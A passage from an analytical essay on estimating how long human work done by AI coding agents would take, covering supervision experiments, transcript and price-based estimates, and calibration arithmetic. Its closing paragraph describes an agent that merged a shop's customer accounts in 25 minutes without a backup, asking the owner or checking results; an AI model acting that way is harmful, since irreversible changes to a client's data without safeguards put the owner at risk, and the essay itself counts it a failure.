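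Anthropic's other evidence is the smooth growth in long turns and the falling number of interventions by its own staff. Both are more relevant than the two durations, but improvements in the models could explain them even if the models have no unused ability.

Many users, especially new ones, quite plausibly supervise agents more closely than they need to. Showing this would take an experiment, because comparing 42 minutes with five hours provides almost no evidence about it. Researchers could give developers tasks of known human length and randomly assign them either to let the agent finish alone or to check it as usual, with the same model throughout. If the results were equally good and serious mistakes no more common without the checks, the checks would have been unnecessary for those tasks.

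### Estimating human time for everyday work

METR's procedure is too expensive for a company that wants to know how difficult its agents' jobs were last month, because the company would have to pay people to repeat finished work. It can instead estimate how long a person would have taken, using the transcript or the price of similar work, and check a sample of the estimates.

METR's exploratory study of Claude Code used the transcript method but had only 34 reliable labels to test the estimates against. If individual estimates typically miss by a factor of three in either direction, 34 labels are still enough to estimate the average bias to within a factor of about 1.5. An estimated total for a thousand jobs could then be useful, but the estimate for any single job would remain very uncertain.

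Prices are another way to check the size of a task. In its June 2026 study, Anthropic estimated what the work in each Claude Code session would cost on a freelance marketplace and calibrated the estimates against a public dataset of real job postings. It calls the prices coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time, which seems the right use. Converting a price into hours requires assuming an hourly rate, since a $200 job is four hours at $50 an hour and two hours at $100. A posted price can also include a premium for urgency or for the risk that the client changes their mind. Agreement with real postings therefore shows that the estimated prices are realistic, but it doesn't test them against measured working time.

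The estimator needs a description of the person as well as the task. The estimate for a developer who has worked on the code for a year and isn't using an AI agent can differ several-fold from the estimate for a competent freelancer who has never seen it. The estimator should see the original request, the state of the project beforehand and the accepted result, but not the agent's running time or number of steps, because an easy job could look hard if the agent ran the same test 56 times. Two people who know the work should estimate independently, and a range such as two to four hours is usually as precise as the method allows.

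The estimates then need to be tested against how long people actually take. Suppose a model estimates four jobs at 30 minutes, one hour, two hours and four hours, and people take 45 minutes, one hour, four hours and eight hours. The ratios of actual to estimated time are 1.5, 1, 2 and 2, with a geometric mean of about 1.6. Multiplying the other estimates by 1.6 would correct the average, but both of the longer jobs took twice as long as estimated, so the correction would probably still be too small for long jobs. The sample therefore needs to include some long jobs, even though they cost the most to time. If someone gives up, their time should stay in the sample as a censored value.

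Human-equivalent time also differs from time saved, because the user spends time writing the request and checking the result, and might never have done the work by hand. An agent that draws 40 charts in ten minutes may have done a day of human work, but it saved the user less than a day if two charts would have been enough.

For the customer-account job, two developers who know the shop might estimate two to three hours, mostly for making a backup, asking the owner what counts as a duplicate, and checking a sample of the merged accounts. The agent did none of this in its 25 minutes. Any estimate of how hard a task the agent can do should therefore count the run as a failure, not as a fast completion of a three-hour task.
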